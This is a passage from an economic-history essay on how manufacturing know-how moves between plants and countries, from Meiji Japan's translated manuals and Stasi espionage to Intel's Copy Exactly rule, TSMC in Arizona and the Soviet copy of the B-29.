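They measured this with two sets of documents. One consisted of summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, and the other of about 460 English-language technical books, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, sorted by industry. For each industry they calculated how similar the vocabulary of its manuals was to that of the patents:

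similarity = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

P records how often each word or pair of words occurs in the patents, and M does the same for the manuals, with less weight on words that occur everywhere. The result is 1 if the patents and manuals use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, because its manuals often mention spindles, rollers and engines, which also appear in the patents. Firewood and charcoal scored below 0.01.

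The measure does not include what the Japanese chose to translate. If it had counted translations, a link with growth might have shown only that officials translated books for industries they already expected to do well.

Between the early 1880s and around 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on patent relevance. Productivity in those industries grew 1.2 points a year faster, which compounds to about 35% over 25 years. The export figure is large, but many of these industries had exported very little at the start. Juhász and colleagues used an economic model to infer productivity from trade flows rather than measuring it in factories. Patent relevance explains only about 11% of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries.

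The timing is harder to explain in other ways. From 1875 to 1880, the industries that had most to learn from British patents grew more slowly than others, as they did in much of the non-industrial world. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895, soon after the books appeared. This relationship also holds when Juhász and colleagues use later British patents or American ones, leave out textiles, or allow for how much steam power each industry used.

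The comparison with other countries gives weaker support. In the relevant industries, exports grew faster in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages than in regions that spoke other languages, by 7.8 percentage points a year per standard deviation of relevance. But in the other regions outside Japan, each standard deviation of relevance went with growth 7.0 points slower, so in the four-language regions it went with growth less than one point faster. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it had started late and had more to learn. That is plausible, but the large effect still comes from one country.

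The knowledge was also old. Countries in this period adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and the British patents in the main measure were at least 28 years old by 1880. Writers had decades to describe cotton spinning, and an American manual of 1851 covered everything from the dimensions of the mill to the upkeep of each machine. By the break-even reasoning, text should do best in a case like this, where the process is settled and has thousands of potential users.

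Juhász and colleagues say that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary but was not sufficient. They cite China, which had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, after a translation drive like Japan's. Incomes did not begin a sustained rise until after 1976, though firms that received Soviet technical support did better than others. They blame Mao's policies, which would make China one of the transfers that failed for reasons other than missing knowledge.

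### Foreign teachers as a rival explanation

Japan relied on people as well as books. A purchasing agent for the old government had advised bringing home "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, along with each dead one. The government later hired 2,400 foreigners, who supplied 9,506 person-years of work, or about four years each. In 1876 their pay was about 2% of government spending. The government also sent people abroad, including about a hundred officials and students on a two-year mission in 1871. Japan may have learned from these people rather than from the books, which appeared at the same time.

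The dates count somewhat against this. The government's hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, but patent relevance began to predict export growth only in the 1890s. If the foreigners had passed their skills straight to industry, the effect should have appeared sooner. They also spent more than half of their time working for schools and colleges or for the ministries responsible for railways, telegraphs and other public works, none of which exported anything.

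Foreign teachers would probably have affected industry only after a delay, though. The Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871 under a Scottish engineer, taught in English from British manuals and sent its students on long placements in mines and companies. Its graduates would have needed years to reach positions where they could change how a mill ran, so the teachers' effect would have come close to the date when the books arrived.

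The patent measure can't separate the effect of books from that of foreign instructors either. It shows which industries had most to learn from Britain, and a British instructor would have taught much the same technology as a British book. A better test would need data on which industries the foreigners worked in, and would compare whether industries with books but no foreigners grew as fast as those with both.

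The cotton mills combined written knowledge with training and help from experts. Several large mills ran training schools whose textbooks were mainly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machinery. The Kagoshima mill began with a book, but British engineers set it up. In the 1890s, mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than mills without one. These engineers had both read the manuals and received practical training.

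Cowan and Foray argued in 1997 that codified knowledge is useful only to people who have invested in learning to read the code. Japan also made that investment. Between 1874 and 1890, its elementary school enrolment rose from about 40% to 91% of boys and from 15% to 72% of girls.

The Meiji study is therefore good evidence that a lack of written knowledge can be a bottleneck, and that supplying it can help a whole economy when the other ingredients are present. But Japan had already hired many experienced people, so the study is weak evidence that text can replace them.

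### What East German spies sent home

East Germany's case comes closer to testing what written knowledge can achieve without visiting experts. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and few people or investments crossed the border. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, responded with industrial espionage. Its informants, many of them engineers, usually stayed in their Western jobs and passed on what they could get.

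In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate how much industrial espionage helped East Germany's productivity. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes a surviving Stasi database of 189,725 items of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date, the source and some keywords. The economists used the keywords to assign each item to one or more of 16 industrial sectors.

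They then looked at total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from given amounts of labour and capital. For each sector, they compared the information received over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three. They controlled for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected all sectors in a given year, patenting and the initial gap. An increase of one standard deviation in this information was associated with the gap narrowing by 6.9 percentage points.

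The Stasi might have spied most in sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the flow of information predicted from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to another industry. Separately, they used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates than the original, although the differences were not statistically significant. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had no access to the stolen material, and found no similar narrowing of the gap.

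In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's main simulation implied a reduction of only about 6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. Even the larger effect is modest, since a 13.3% reduction would have lowered East German productivity in 1989 from about 35% of the West German level, the working paper's figure, to about 30%.

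Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few items. The Stasi began grading its information in 1980 and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect per item, while the much more common "average" and "valuable" items had no clear effect. Items graded as low in value also seemed to help, which doesn't fit the pattern, but the results still suggest that most of the paper the spies collected was of little use to a factory.

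The material included hardware as well as documents. By 1970 East German specialists had taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360. In 1986 the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for "documents and samples" of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 one source supplied the technology for the chip, and another delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits, along with what appears to have been a memory chip. An engineer with a sample can measure things that no document mentions. Glitz and Meyersson do not estimate separate effects for documents and samples, so their result can't show what documents alone would have achieved.

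The recipients could also ask for what they lacked. Firms submitted wish-lists to the Stasi, which had a branch office on Zeiss's premises. A plant that receives a fixed package and no further information is worse off, even if it obtained the package legally.

Prior ability also mattered. The estimated effect was about twelve times as large in sectors where East German productivity was closest to the West German level as in sectors where it was furthest behind. In the sectors furthest behind, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use the information.

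Computers and electronics, the sector the Stasi cared about most, was among the sectors where East Germany was far behind. It accounted for about two-thirds of the items assigned to any sector. Even so, the gap widened, with West German productivity in the sector rising from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate from a simulation that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 times without espionage.

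## What it costs to move a process, and how firms do it

East German factories had to work from whatever their informants could send. A firm that moves a process to its own new plant can open its files, answer questions and lend its engineers, but the move still costs money. Economists have used that cost to measure how hard know-how is to transfer when nobody is hiding it.

David Teece was the first to put figures on the cost of moving a process. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), he studied 26 international projects and measured how difficult a successful transfer had been by the value of the resources it used. According to the MIT economist Eric von Hippel, in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Teece counted the cost of passing on and absorbing knowledge about organisation, operations, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but left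 out knowledge contained in machines, blueprints and technical specifications.

Transfer costs averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. If the shaft firm's plant abroad costs $20 million in all, transfer would account for $3.8 million at the average share, $400,000 at the lowest and $11.8 million at the highest. A manager who budgets only for the building, the lathes and the drawings could therefore underestimate the total cost slightly or by more than half.

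Teece found that transfers cost less when the sender had already transferred the same technology and when the recipient had more manufacturing experience. Engineers who have started up three plants know what the staff at a fourth will ask, and experienced staff ask fewer questions. The effect of earlier transfers is also consistent with the break-even calculation for manuals.

The 19% includes more than the cost of transferring tacit knowledge. Much of what Teece counted, such as a quality-control procedure, could have been written down, and firms still have to pay people while they read and practise it. The sample is small and half a century old. It also includes only transfers that worked, so it leaves out projects in which the recipient never acquired the know-how.

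### Sticky information

Von Hippel defines the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same cutting-speed table may cost almost nothing to send to one plant but a lot to send to another, where someone must first teach the staff to read it.

The definition deliberately ignores the reason for the cost. A $100,000 licence fee for a recipe that anyone could copy in a minute makes the recipe as sticky as one that takes $100,000 of training to pass on. That suits von Hippel's purpose, which is to predict where firms will do their problem-solving. It is less useful for diagnosing a failed transfer, because it combines secrecy, missing skill and missing documents in one number. (Transfer cost, as Teece measured it, leaves out the licence fee.)

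Von Hippel lists the possible causes separately. Some information is costly to move because it is tacit, and some because there is so much of it and nobody knows beforehand which part will matter. He quotes a physicist, whom Collins had interviewed, on why a gravitational-wave detector is hard to copy. The critical detail might be how the builder glued on his sensors, and the builder might forget to mention that his technician always weighs them down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

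Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied how this works in factories by following 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards automatically. To diagnose a fault, engineers from the laboratory that had designed the machine drove two or three hours to the plant, watched the machine fail, ran tests, took the results back and often had to return. The work moved between plant and laboratory about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. The engineers could not tell which facts to ask for until they had started work on the problem, even though no single fact was expensive to send.

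A skilled visitor may therefore be valuable even where all the missing knowledge could be put in an email. The visitor sees the plant and knows enough to pick out what matters, including things nobody thought to ask about in writing.

Stickiness also depends on the recipient. Von Hippel draws here on Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, in 1990. They argued that this ability is "largely a function of the firm's prior related knowledge". That knowledge includes basic skills, a shared vocabulary, and what the firm has learned from its own research, production and training. Machinists who have turned steel for years can see at once which steps in a plan for turning brass are new. The plants that most need outside knowledge therefore tend to pay the most to absorb it. A firm can lower its future transfer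 costs by doing some of the work itself now, even if it does the work badly.

### Whether people can't learn or won't

Managers often blame a failed transfer on people at the old plant not wanting to share what they know, or people at the new one not wanting to be told. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) tested this explanation on transfers within firms, where patents and legal barriers should matter least.

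He measured difficulty by what he called eventfulness, the extent to which people had to improvise because their usual routines had failed. He did not use cost because firms rarely know what the same transfer would have cost without difficulties, and because a routine problem can cost as much as one that needs senior managers' attention. He asked about eventfulness at four stages: before the decision to transfer, during preparation, during ramp-up, and afterwards as the practice became routine. A fifth measure covered delays, overspending and unmet expectations.

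Eight companies took part, among them Chevron, British Petroleum and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, one questionnaire went to the unit that had the practice, one to the unit receiving it and one to a third party. Szulanski got 271 back, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices. The respondents also rated nine possible barriers. He then combined the five measures of difficulty into one score and the nine barriers into another, choosing the weights that made the two scores correlate as strongly as possible:

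difficulty = a₁·d₁ + … + a₅·d₅

barriers = b₁·x₁ + … + b₉·x₉

The correlation was 0.87, so the two scores shared about three-quarters of their variation. The weights on the barriers show how much each contributed.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity (nobody is sure why the practice works) | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
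| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organisation | 0.10 |
| Practice not yet proven | 0.09 |
| Source not seen as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient has trouble keeping new practices going | −0.25 |

Szulanski concludes that knowledge barriers clearly outweigh motivation, and that incentive schemes alone are the wrong remedy. The negative weight in the last row was unexpected. He suggests that a unit good at keeping practices also keeps its old ones, which it has to unlearn before it can adopt new ones.

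The result is useful, but weaker than it looks in the table. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. In a second analysis, which used 142, the same three barriers had the largest weights, but the smaller weights changed. The sample also leaves out most abandoned transfers. Szulanski included only companies that had strong incentives to transfer good practice and were already trying to. If nearly everyone in the sample was fairly willing, differences in willingness could not explain much, however important they are elsewhere. He also counts a poor relationship as a knowledge barrier because it blocks the flow of knowledge, but people who dislike each other may also not try to share what they know.

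The practices also included some from outside factories, such as software procedures and staff appraisal. Ramp-up difficulty, which matters most to a new plant, had a weight of only 0.07 in the difficulty score, although it tended to accompany difficulty during preparation.

Causal ambiguity is the most interesting entry for manufacturing. Staff at the old plant know that their process works but not why, so they can't tell staff at the new plant which details to keep. In the terms used for the shaft plant, the reason it works is knowledge that nobody yet has.

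### Copying what nobody understands

Intel chose to keep all of them. In the 1980s the company was better at inventing chips than at making them. Every time it moved a new technology from development to a factory, yield fell and then slowly recovered. Staff called the U-shaped plot of yield against time "the Intel U", according to an issue of the company's technology journal (Intel, 1998).

In the recorded talk *Copy Exactly* (Stanford eCorner, 2009), former Intel chairman Craig Barrett says the company had about six large plants that nominally ran the same technology. Each had its own equipment and recipes, and moving a product between them was next to impossible. Each plant manager had made local improvements that looked sensible. The differences caused tolerable trouble when chip features were about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. As features shrank, details that engineers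 had treated as negligible began to matter, including outside air pressure, the temperature of the rinsing water and, in one case, the length of a cooling hose, which ruined a process.

Intel's "Copy Exactly!" rule required a new plant to reproduce everything that might affect the process. It allowed exceptions only where copying was physically impossible, as with European mains voltage, or where a change had an overwhelming benefit. The procedure went roughly as follows.

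1. Before the transfer starts, the development line and the new plant come under one system of change control. An engineer at either site may still propose an improvement, but both sites must adopt it, normally within a week of each other.
2. The new plant installs the same equipment in the same way, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers record each difference on a form, with its risks and a plan to remove it.
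3. Engineers compare the physical inputs at both sites, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures.
4. They then compare the result of each process step, such as the thickness of a film, followed by small test circuits and finally finished chips. Each comparison has to pass a statistical test before they go on to the next.
5. If a comparison fails, they look for the cause among the earlier ones. They may not turn some other setting to bring the result back into line.
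6. Engineers from both sites audit both lines, and go on doing so for a time after production starts.

The fifth step is useful, though it looks fussy, because an easy correction can leave the original difference in place. If a film comes out slightly thin, leaving the wafer in the chamber longer will fix the thickness, but the extra time may alter something that nobody measures. The two lines would then have the same film thickness but differ in two other ways.

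Copying also makes faults easier to find. If a new plant makes n changes, any combination of them might cause trouble. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten changes give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Engineers have better methods than trying them all, but the search still grows quickly. At one Intel plant that had copied the process, a subtle fault appeared in the metal lines on the chips. The plant had so few known differences from the original that engineers narrowed the fault to two possible causes almost at once, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe.

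Before the rule, Intel lost three months to a reliability problem at a new factory for its 0.8-micron chips and needed about a year to reach matching yields. Under the rule, two new factories for the 0.5-micron generation matched the development line from the start. These are Intel's own figures, and the rule was not the only change. By Barrett's account, the company had already retrained its whole workforce in statistical methods in the late 1980s. Intel kept the practice, and *Manufacturing Capital*, part of its annual report for 2020, says that new processes move "identically" from a central development plant to each factory.

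Copy Exactly can transfer what Collins calls unrecognized knowledge, such as the shaft operators' habit of leaving brass beside the lathe overnight. But the plant also copies habits that do nothing or do harm, and has to wait before trying anything better. Terwiesch and Xu treat this as a trade-off. During ramp-up, engineers are learning to close the gap between the recipe and the process as it really runs, and every change to the recipe disturbs that learning.

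The method also requires a working plant whose owner will let the copiers in to measure its pipes, so a firm that has only the documents cannot use it.

The rule also didn't settle whether people were willing to follow it, despite what Szulanski's weights suggest. Barrett remembers proposing it to 21 senior manufacturing managers, one of whom asked whether they would get a vote. He told them they would, and that he had 22 votes. He says the rule still drives many Intel engineers mad because they think they should be free to adjust their own plant.

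### Sending people

Even Intel, which copied its method of training operators, could not copy the operators themselves. Firms usually transfer the know-how behind a process by sending people in both directions between the old site and the new one.

Well before its own machines arrive, the new plant hires a core of engineers and technicians and sends them to the old plant. There they work ordinary shifts beside the regular staff, long enough to see machines break down and materials cause problems. Experienced staff from the old plant then travel to the new one, where they install and adjust the equipment, run the first batches and work beside the local staff during the handover. They leave in stages, and the specialists in rare faults usually leave last.

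Madsen, Riis and Waehrens (2008) help explain the long stay in *The knowledge dimension of manufacturing transfers*. They followed three transfers over a year and a half and interviewed 59 operators, managers and technical staff on both sides. They found that planners concentrate on the physical move and the explicit knowledge needed for normal operation. Planners pay too little attention to what operators know about abnormal situations, although a process is rarely robust enough to run without that knowledge in a new place. They propose sorting operators' tasks by situation, from routine to unusual, asking what people do in each, and building the training around the answers. They tried this in a fourth case. Much of the seemingly hidden knowledge can therefore be written down once operators are asked about it.

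Dietrich (2024), in *Identifying Required Tacit Knowledge and Influencing Factors of Technology Transfers*, finds that transfers in drug manufacturing also often favour codified knowledge, and that leaving out the tacit part may delay projects. Her doctoral thesis uses interviews and group discussions to study the transfer of a biotech process from a German development department to an American manufacturing department. She lists 30 practices that can help and 32 influences on whether knowledge is passed on, including team structure, motivation and culture. Since she studied one transfer as an insider and did not measure the delays, her lists are more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how much each practice helps.

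Sending people is expensive. Suppose the shaft firm sends 40 new employees to the old plant for six months at $8,000 a month each, and lends ten experts to the new plant for a year at $15,000 a month each:

40 × 6 × $8,000 + 10 × 12 × $15,000 = $3.72 million

That is 18.6% of a $20 million project, about Teece's average. The figures are invented, but they show that wages and travel alone can account for a share of this size. They leave out what the old plant loses while ten of its best people are away.

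Some of what visitors learn could have been written down. Barrett went to Japan about 20 times in the mid-1980s to see why its chipmakers were beating Intel. After two years of tours, he and his colleagues concluded that the Japanese were applying statistical control and good engineering discipline and expecting much more of a production line, none of which was very sophisticated or secret. Statistical control had been in American textbooks for decades, but Intel's managers seem to have learned from the visits that it was worth the trouble.

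### TSMC in Arizona

The best-known recent transfer of this kind is the move of advanced chipmaking from Taiwan to Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, announced the plant in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought experienced staff from Taiwan to Phoenix. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

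In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production at its Arizona plant would slip to 2025. He said too few workers had the specialised skills to install chipmaking equipment, and that TSMC would send technicians from Taiwan to train local ones. These were the skills of pipefitters and electricians, although the delay is often attributed to the secrets of chipmaking. Local building unions disputed the shortage, accused the company of using it as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour, and lobbied against visas for the Taiwanese technicians. The two sides reached an agreement only in December 2023. Permits added to the delay. Liu's successor, C. C. Wei, said in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan because so many steps needed approval.

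Once the building was ready, the process seems to have moved well. Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, told an online audience that the yield, or share of usable chips, in Phoenix was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, Bloomberg reported in October 2024. In January 2025 Wei told investors that the plant had begun volume production in the last quarter of 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

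TSMC does not publish the yields, and it had an incentive to reassure customers and two governments. But if the figures are even roughly right, know-how that took years to build up in Taiwan was working on another continent within months of the start. Conditions were close to ideal, since TSMC owned the recipient, the process had already run in Taiwan for more than two years, and people who had run it there were on the factory floor. The case shows that moving experienced people can transfer such know-how, but not how much would have transferred without them.

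### The battery plant in Georgia

On 4 September 2025, US immigration officers raided the site near Savannah, Georgia, where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a joint battery plant. They detained 475 people, and the site lost its specialists in one day. More than 300 of those detained were South Korean, and most of the South Koreans flew home a week later. Many had come on short business visas or visa waivers, and American officials said they were working illegally.

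Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months, and that some of the skills needed were not available in the United States. Charles Kuck, a lawyer for several of the detained workers, told the Associated Press that no American company made the machines they were installing. He estimated that training Americans for the work would take three to five years, though he was arguing for his clients.

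The delay is poor evidence of how much tacit knowledge the Koreans had. Losing several hundred workers of any kind would slow a building site, and the raid stopped work for others as well. Some of the absent engineers surely knew how to align machines that nobody else in Georgia had seen, but Muñoz's two or three months also had to cover finding replacements and getting them visas. The companies wanted to send their know-how, but immigration law, or their failure to comply with it, stopped them. After talks with Seoul, the US government addressed this by confirming that short business visas allow Korean staff to install, service and repair equipment that their companies have sold or supplied.

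### Chinese engineers and Chinese batteries

Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, assembles most of Apple's iPhones. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Foxconn had told hundreds of Chinese engineers and technicians to return home from its iPhone factories in southern India, and that more than 300 had already left. Foxconn gave no public reason. Earlier that year, Bloomberg had reported that officials in Beijing were quietly encouraging companies not to move technology and equipment to India and South-East Asia, so the recall may have been political.

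People Bloomberg spoke to said the withdrawal would hurt the efficiency of the lines but not the quality of the phones. That makes sense if the Indian staff could already do the work and the Chinese engineers were mainly making it faster. Apple's suppliers had assembled phones in India since 2017, and Foxconn kept support staff from Taiwan there. In August, Bloomberg reported that Indian factories would for the first time make every model of the new iPhone from its launch. So the withdrawal did not stop production, though nobody outside the company can say how much it reduced yield or speed. Removing experts late in a transfer, when others have had years to learn from them, does much less damage than keeping them away at the start.

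China has also put this kind of restriction into law. In July 2025 its Ministry of Commerce added methods for making certain battery materials to its list of restricted technologies. One of these materials is lithium iron phosphate, which is used in the positive electrode of many cheaper batteries. A Chinese company now needs a licence to pass the methods on to a foreign plant, whether by sale, investment or technical cooperation. In October China introduced wider controls on some high-performance batteries, electrode materials and the machines that make them. In November, after a trade truce with the United States, it suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the July restrictions in place.

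Researchers at the University of Texas published the chemistry in 1997, and many of the early patents have expired, yet by 2025 nearly all the world's production was in China. Part of the reason may be know-how that the papers left out, such as how to coat the particles evenly by the tonne. But China's producers also had subsidies, cheap materials, a vast home market and, for years, favourable patent terms. A Western plant that failed to match their costs could lack any of these advantages. The controls suggest that the Chinese government believes its companies have know-how worth guarding, but they don't show how long a capable firm would need to rebuild it without Chinese help.

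## Transfers in which documents or machines came without experienced people

Manufacturers have sometimes had to make a product without help from the original maker's people, usually because of a war or a political dispute. Some had only patents or drawings, while others had a captured product to take apart or new machines that nobody had shown them how to run. These cases give a rough idea of how far a capable manufacturer can get alone. But most of these manufacturers lacked other things besides know-how, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from missing know-how.

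### Dyes and ammonia from seized patents

Before the First World War, the United States depended on Germany for its dyes. According to the teaching site LearnChemE, these imports stopped in 1915, and the shortage led DuPont, then an explosives maker, to start making dyes. After the country entered the war, the government seized German patents. In the spring of 1919 it sold about 4,800 of them to the Chemical Foundation, a new company that licensed them to American firms. Time gives the price as roughly $50 each.

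The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026) recounts that A. Mitchell Palmer, the official in charge of seized property, cared less about the money in dyes than about the scientific talent and know-how that the seized dye patents represented. Only the patents changed hands in the sale, and the chemists stayed in Germany. The government later sued to undo the sale and lost. Justice Butler's judgment in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* settled who owned the patents, which had been only part of the difficulty.

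In a statement quoted in *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, a 1921 newspaper report, DuPont said it had hired two German chemists to interpret the seized patents and help put them into practice, because the patent office's records were often incomplete. DuPont had a good reason to describe their work as explaining public documents, since German authorities had issued warrants for dye experts it had engaged, and it was denying that it had brought them over to reveal trade secrets. Whether the chemists explained the patents or revealed trade secrets, DuPont wanted more information than the patents provided.

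A patent can describe a reaction accurately but leave out the temperature or purity needed to make it profitable. Losses compound from step to step, so a plant that gets 90% of the possible product from each of five successive reactions ends up with 59% overall, while one that gets 70% from each ends up with 17%.

The second works needs about three and a half times as much raw material per kilogram of dye, even though it follows the same published route. The figures are invented, but they show how a firm could make a dye but not profit from it.

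DuPont's chemists also had books to work from. Hagley's *Color Studies* describes papers from the company's New Jersey dye works, which include translations from a major German work on dye making. Despite having patents, books and its own chemists, DuPont struggled at first. According to LearnChemE, it eventually succeeded with help from British and German experts. It was still recruiting Germans six years after the imports stopped.

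American firms had other disadvantages besides missing know-how. A Chemical Foundation pamphlet describes how German universities trained so many chemists that competition for jobs kept their salaries very low, and how closely manufacturers worked with professors. The Foundation wanted Americans to see German industry as formidable, so it may have exaggerated. But a firm with plenty of cheap chemists can afford to try many more variations of a process, and German companies had been doing so for decades. An American firm with a perfect set of German manuals might still have struggled to match German costs.

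The US had similar trouble making ammonia, which is needed for fertiliser and explosives. In 1918 the government built a plant at Sheffield, Alabama, to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air by a variant of the German Haber process, but never got it to run properly. A government laboratory founded the next year did long research on catalysts, and a private company began production at Syracuse, New York, in 1921. Secrecy was part of the problem, because German firms already had some of the knowledge the Americans were looking for. The Alabama plant was also a rushed wartime project, and holding hot hydrogen at high pressure was a new problem for American engineers. Better disclosure would have saved the Americans some of the research, but probably not all of it.

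### Diesel engines in India

In 1962 the American engine maker Cummins set up a joint venture with an Indian company, Kirloskar Oil Engines. Cummins held half the shares and Kirloskar about a quarter, according to Cummins' *India Legacy*, a company timeline. Kirloskar already had experience making engines; Time's *India Ancient Gods Modern Methods* reports that the Kirloskar companies made 65% of India's diesel engines and exported nearly a fifth of them.

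Jack Baranson, a World Bank economist, studied the venture in his book *Manufacturing Problems in India* (1967). He returned to its lessons in articles and speeches, now kept in the World Bank archive folder *Baranson, Jack*. He explains that a transfer like this one involves thousands of process steps and hundreds of material standards and manufacturing specifications. Engineers can send all of these abroad, but not the suppliers on whom the specifications depend.

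An American drawing might call for a forging in a particular grade of steel, to a tolerance that several nearby firms could meet. Those firms often knew more about the part than the engine maker did and advised it on the design. Baranson found that in developing countries the manufacturer instead had to teach its suppliers quality control and even help them choose equipment. Materials that an American buyer could order from stock, such as raw castings, forgings, and even nuts and bolts, had to be specially made there in small batches, at higher cost or lower quality.

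The drawings could therefore be complete and correct but still impossible to follow. The plant's engineers had to decide whether to relax a material standard, change a tolerance or redesign the part. Each choice required someone who knew the reasons for the original specifications, which drawings rarely include. Baranson thought Japan was far better able to adapt foreign designs than India or Mexico. A new plant and its parent company exchanged questions most often while production was being phased in, which could take several years in less industrialized countries.

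The Cummins case only partly fits among transfers without experienced people, because Cummins owned half the business and had every reason to help. But this makes the case more useful for identifying causes, because if the plant had trouble even with a willing partner, much of that trouble must have come from outside the plant.

Baranson's later figures on vehicles in Latin America support the same conclusion. An American manufacturer gave him its 1967 costs, with separate figures for engine and transmission parts that it machined in its own local plants and those it bought from local suppliers.

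| Country | Made in the firm's plant (US cost = 100) | Bought from local suppliers (US cost = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 190 | 400 |
| Brazil | 130 | 270 |
| Mexico | 190 | 240 |

The parts cost less where the firm's own engineers were in charge, which is consistent with know-how lowering costs. But the firm presumably chose to make the parts it could make most cheaply, and import restrictions let suppliers charge high prices. Small scale also raised costs, since the Latin American plants made 20,000 to 30,000 vehicles a year, a tenth or less of a comparable American production run. One European carmaker told Baranson that a factory with a fiftieth of the output needed ten times the investment per car. Baranson attributed most of the extra cost to low volume, but acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of scale from that of inexperience.

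Governments demanded a high share of local parts to save foreign currency, and companies agreed because they wanted the licence, so neither had much incentive to plan realistically. Baranson says both underestimated how long it would take to develop suppliers.

Sometimes the documents were faulty. *When Britain 'gave' India the Bullet* (2024), a blog post about the motorcycle maker Royal Enfield, quotes a February 1963 memo from a managing director who had just visited India, where a growing share of the parts for the firm's Bullet motorcycle was being made. Staff there had complained that drawings sent from Britain were incomplete or did not match the actual parts. The British factory could have kept making good motorcycles from bad drawings for years, since its machinists knew what the parts looked like. Someone without any tacit knowledge could have corrected most of the errors by measuring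 spare parts with a micrometer.

A buyer can also choose a product that is easier to make. According to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, Eicher Tractors India introduced a tractor that was obsolete in its country of origin but suited rural India. The company made it using both traditional and modern methods. After comparing this case with four others, UNIDO still concludes that moving complex technology to a new environment creates problems.

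### Copying a bomber

The Soviet Union had no such partner when it copied the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed there later, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft within two years. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, about 23 months later, and by 1950 more than 270 were in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

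Tupolev had neither Boeing's production drawings nor its staff. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* reports that the captured aircraft had manuals aboard, and that Soviet intelligence had already collected other manuals, photographs and stolen technical material. But manuals of this kind explain how to fly and maintain an aircraft, so the engineers had to study the aircraft itself to work out how to build one.

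They took one bomber apart, kept a second intact for reference and continued to fly the third. They measured, weighed and photographed every part and analysed its material, and draughtsmen then prepared thousands of new drawings in metric units. The aircraft had over 100,000 components, and some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes helped reproduce them.

A sample can show many details that a drawing omits. Someone copying the TEA laser from a working example would have seen at once where the capacitor sat. But a finished part does not show how its maker produced it or how much a copy can differ without causing problems, and the Soviet engineers soon had to make parts that differed from the originals.

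Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses. Suppose a panel used sheet 1.63 mm thick (0.064 inch), and the nearest Soviet sizes were 1.5 and 1.8 mm. The weight of a panel rises in proportion to its thickness, but its stiffness in bending rises with the cube:

(1.5 / 1.63)³ ≈ 0.78, 1.8 / 1.63 ≈ 1.10

With these illustrative sizes, the thinner sheet would be 22% less stiff and the thicker one 10% heavier. The bomber would have been much too heavy if engineers had always chosen the thicker sheet, and too weak if they had always chosen the thinner one. Instead, they calculated the strength each part needed, chose the sheet accordingly, and kept the whole aircraft within 1% of its target weight. They could do this only because they already knew how to design aircraft.

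The Soviet engineers also had other relevant experience. The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, and its factories had just built huge numbers of combat aircraft. Tupolev was working on his own four-engined bomber when Stalin cancelled it. His deputy, Dmitry Markov, had worked on Soviet versions of an American Vultee aircraft, and one air regiment flew 32 American bombers of other types.

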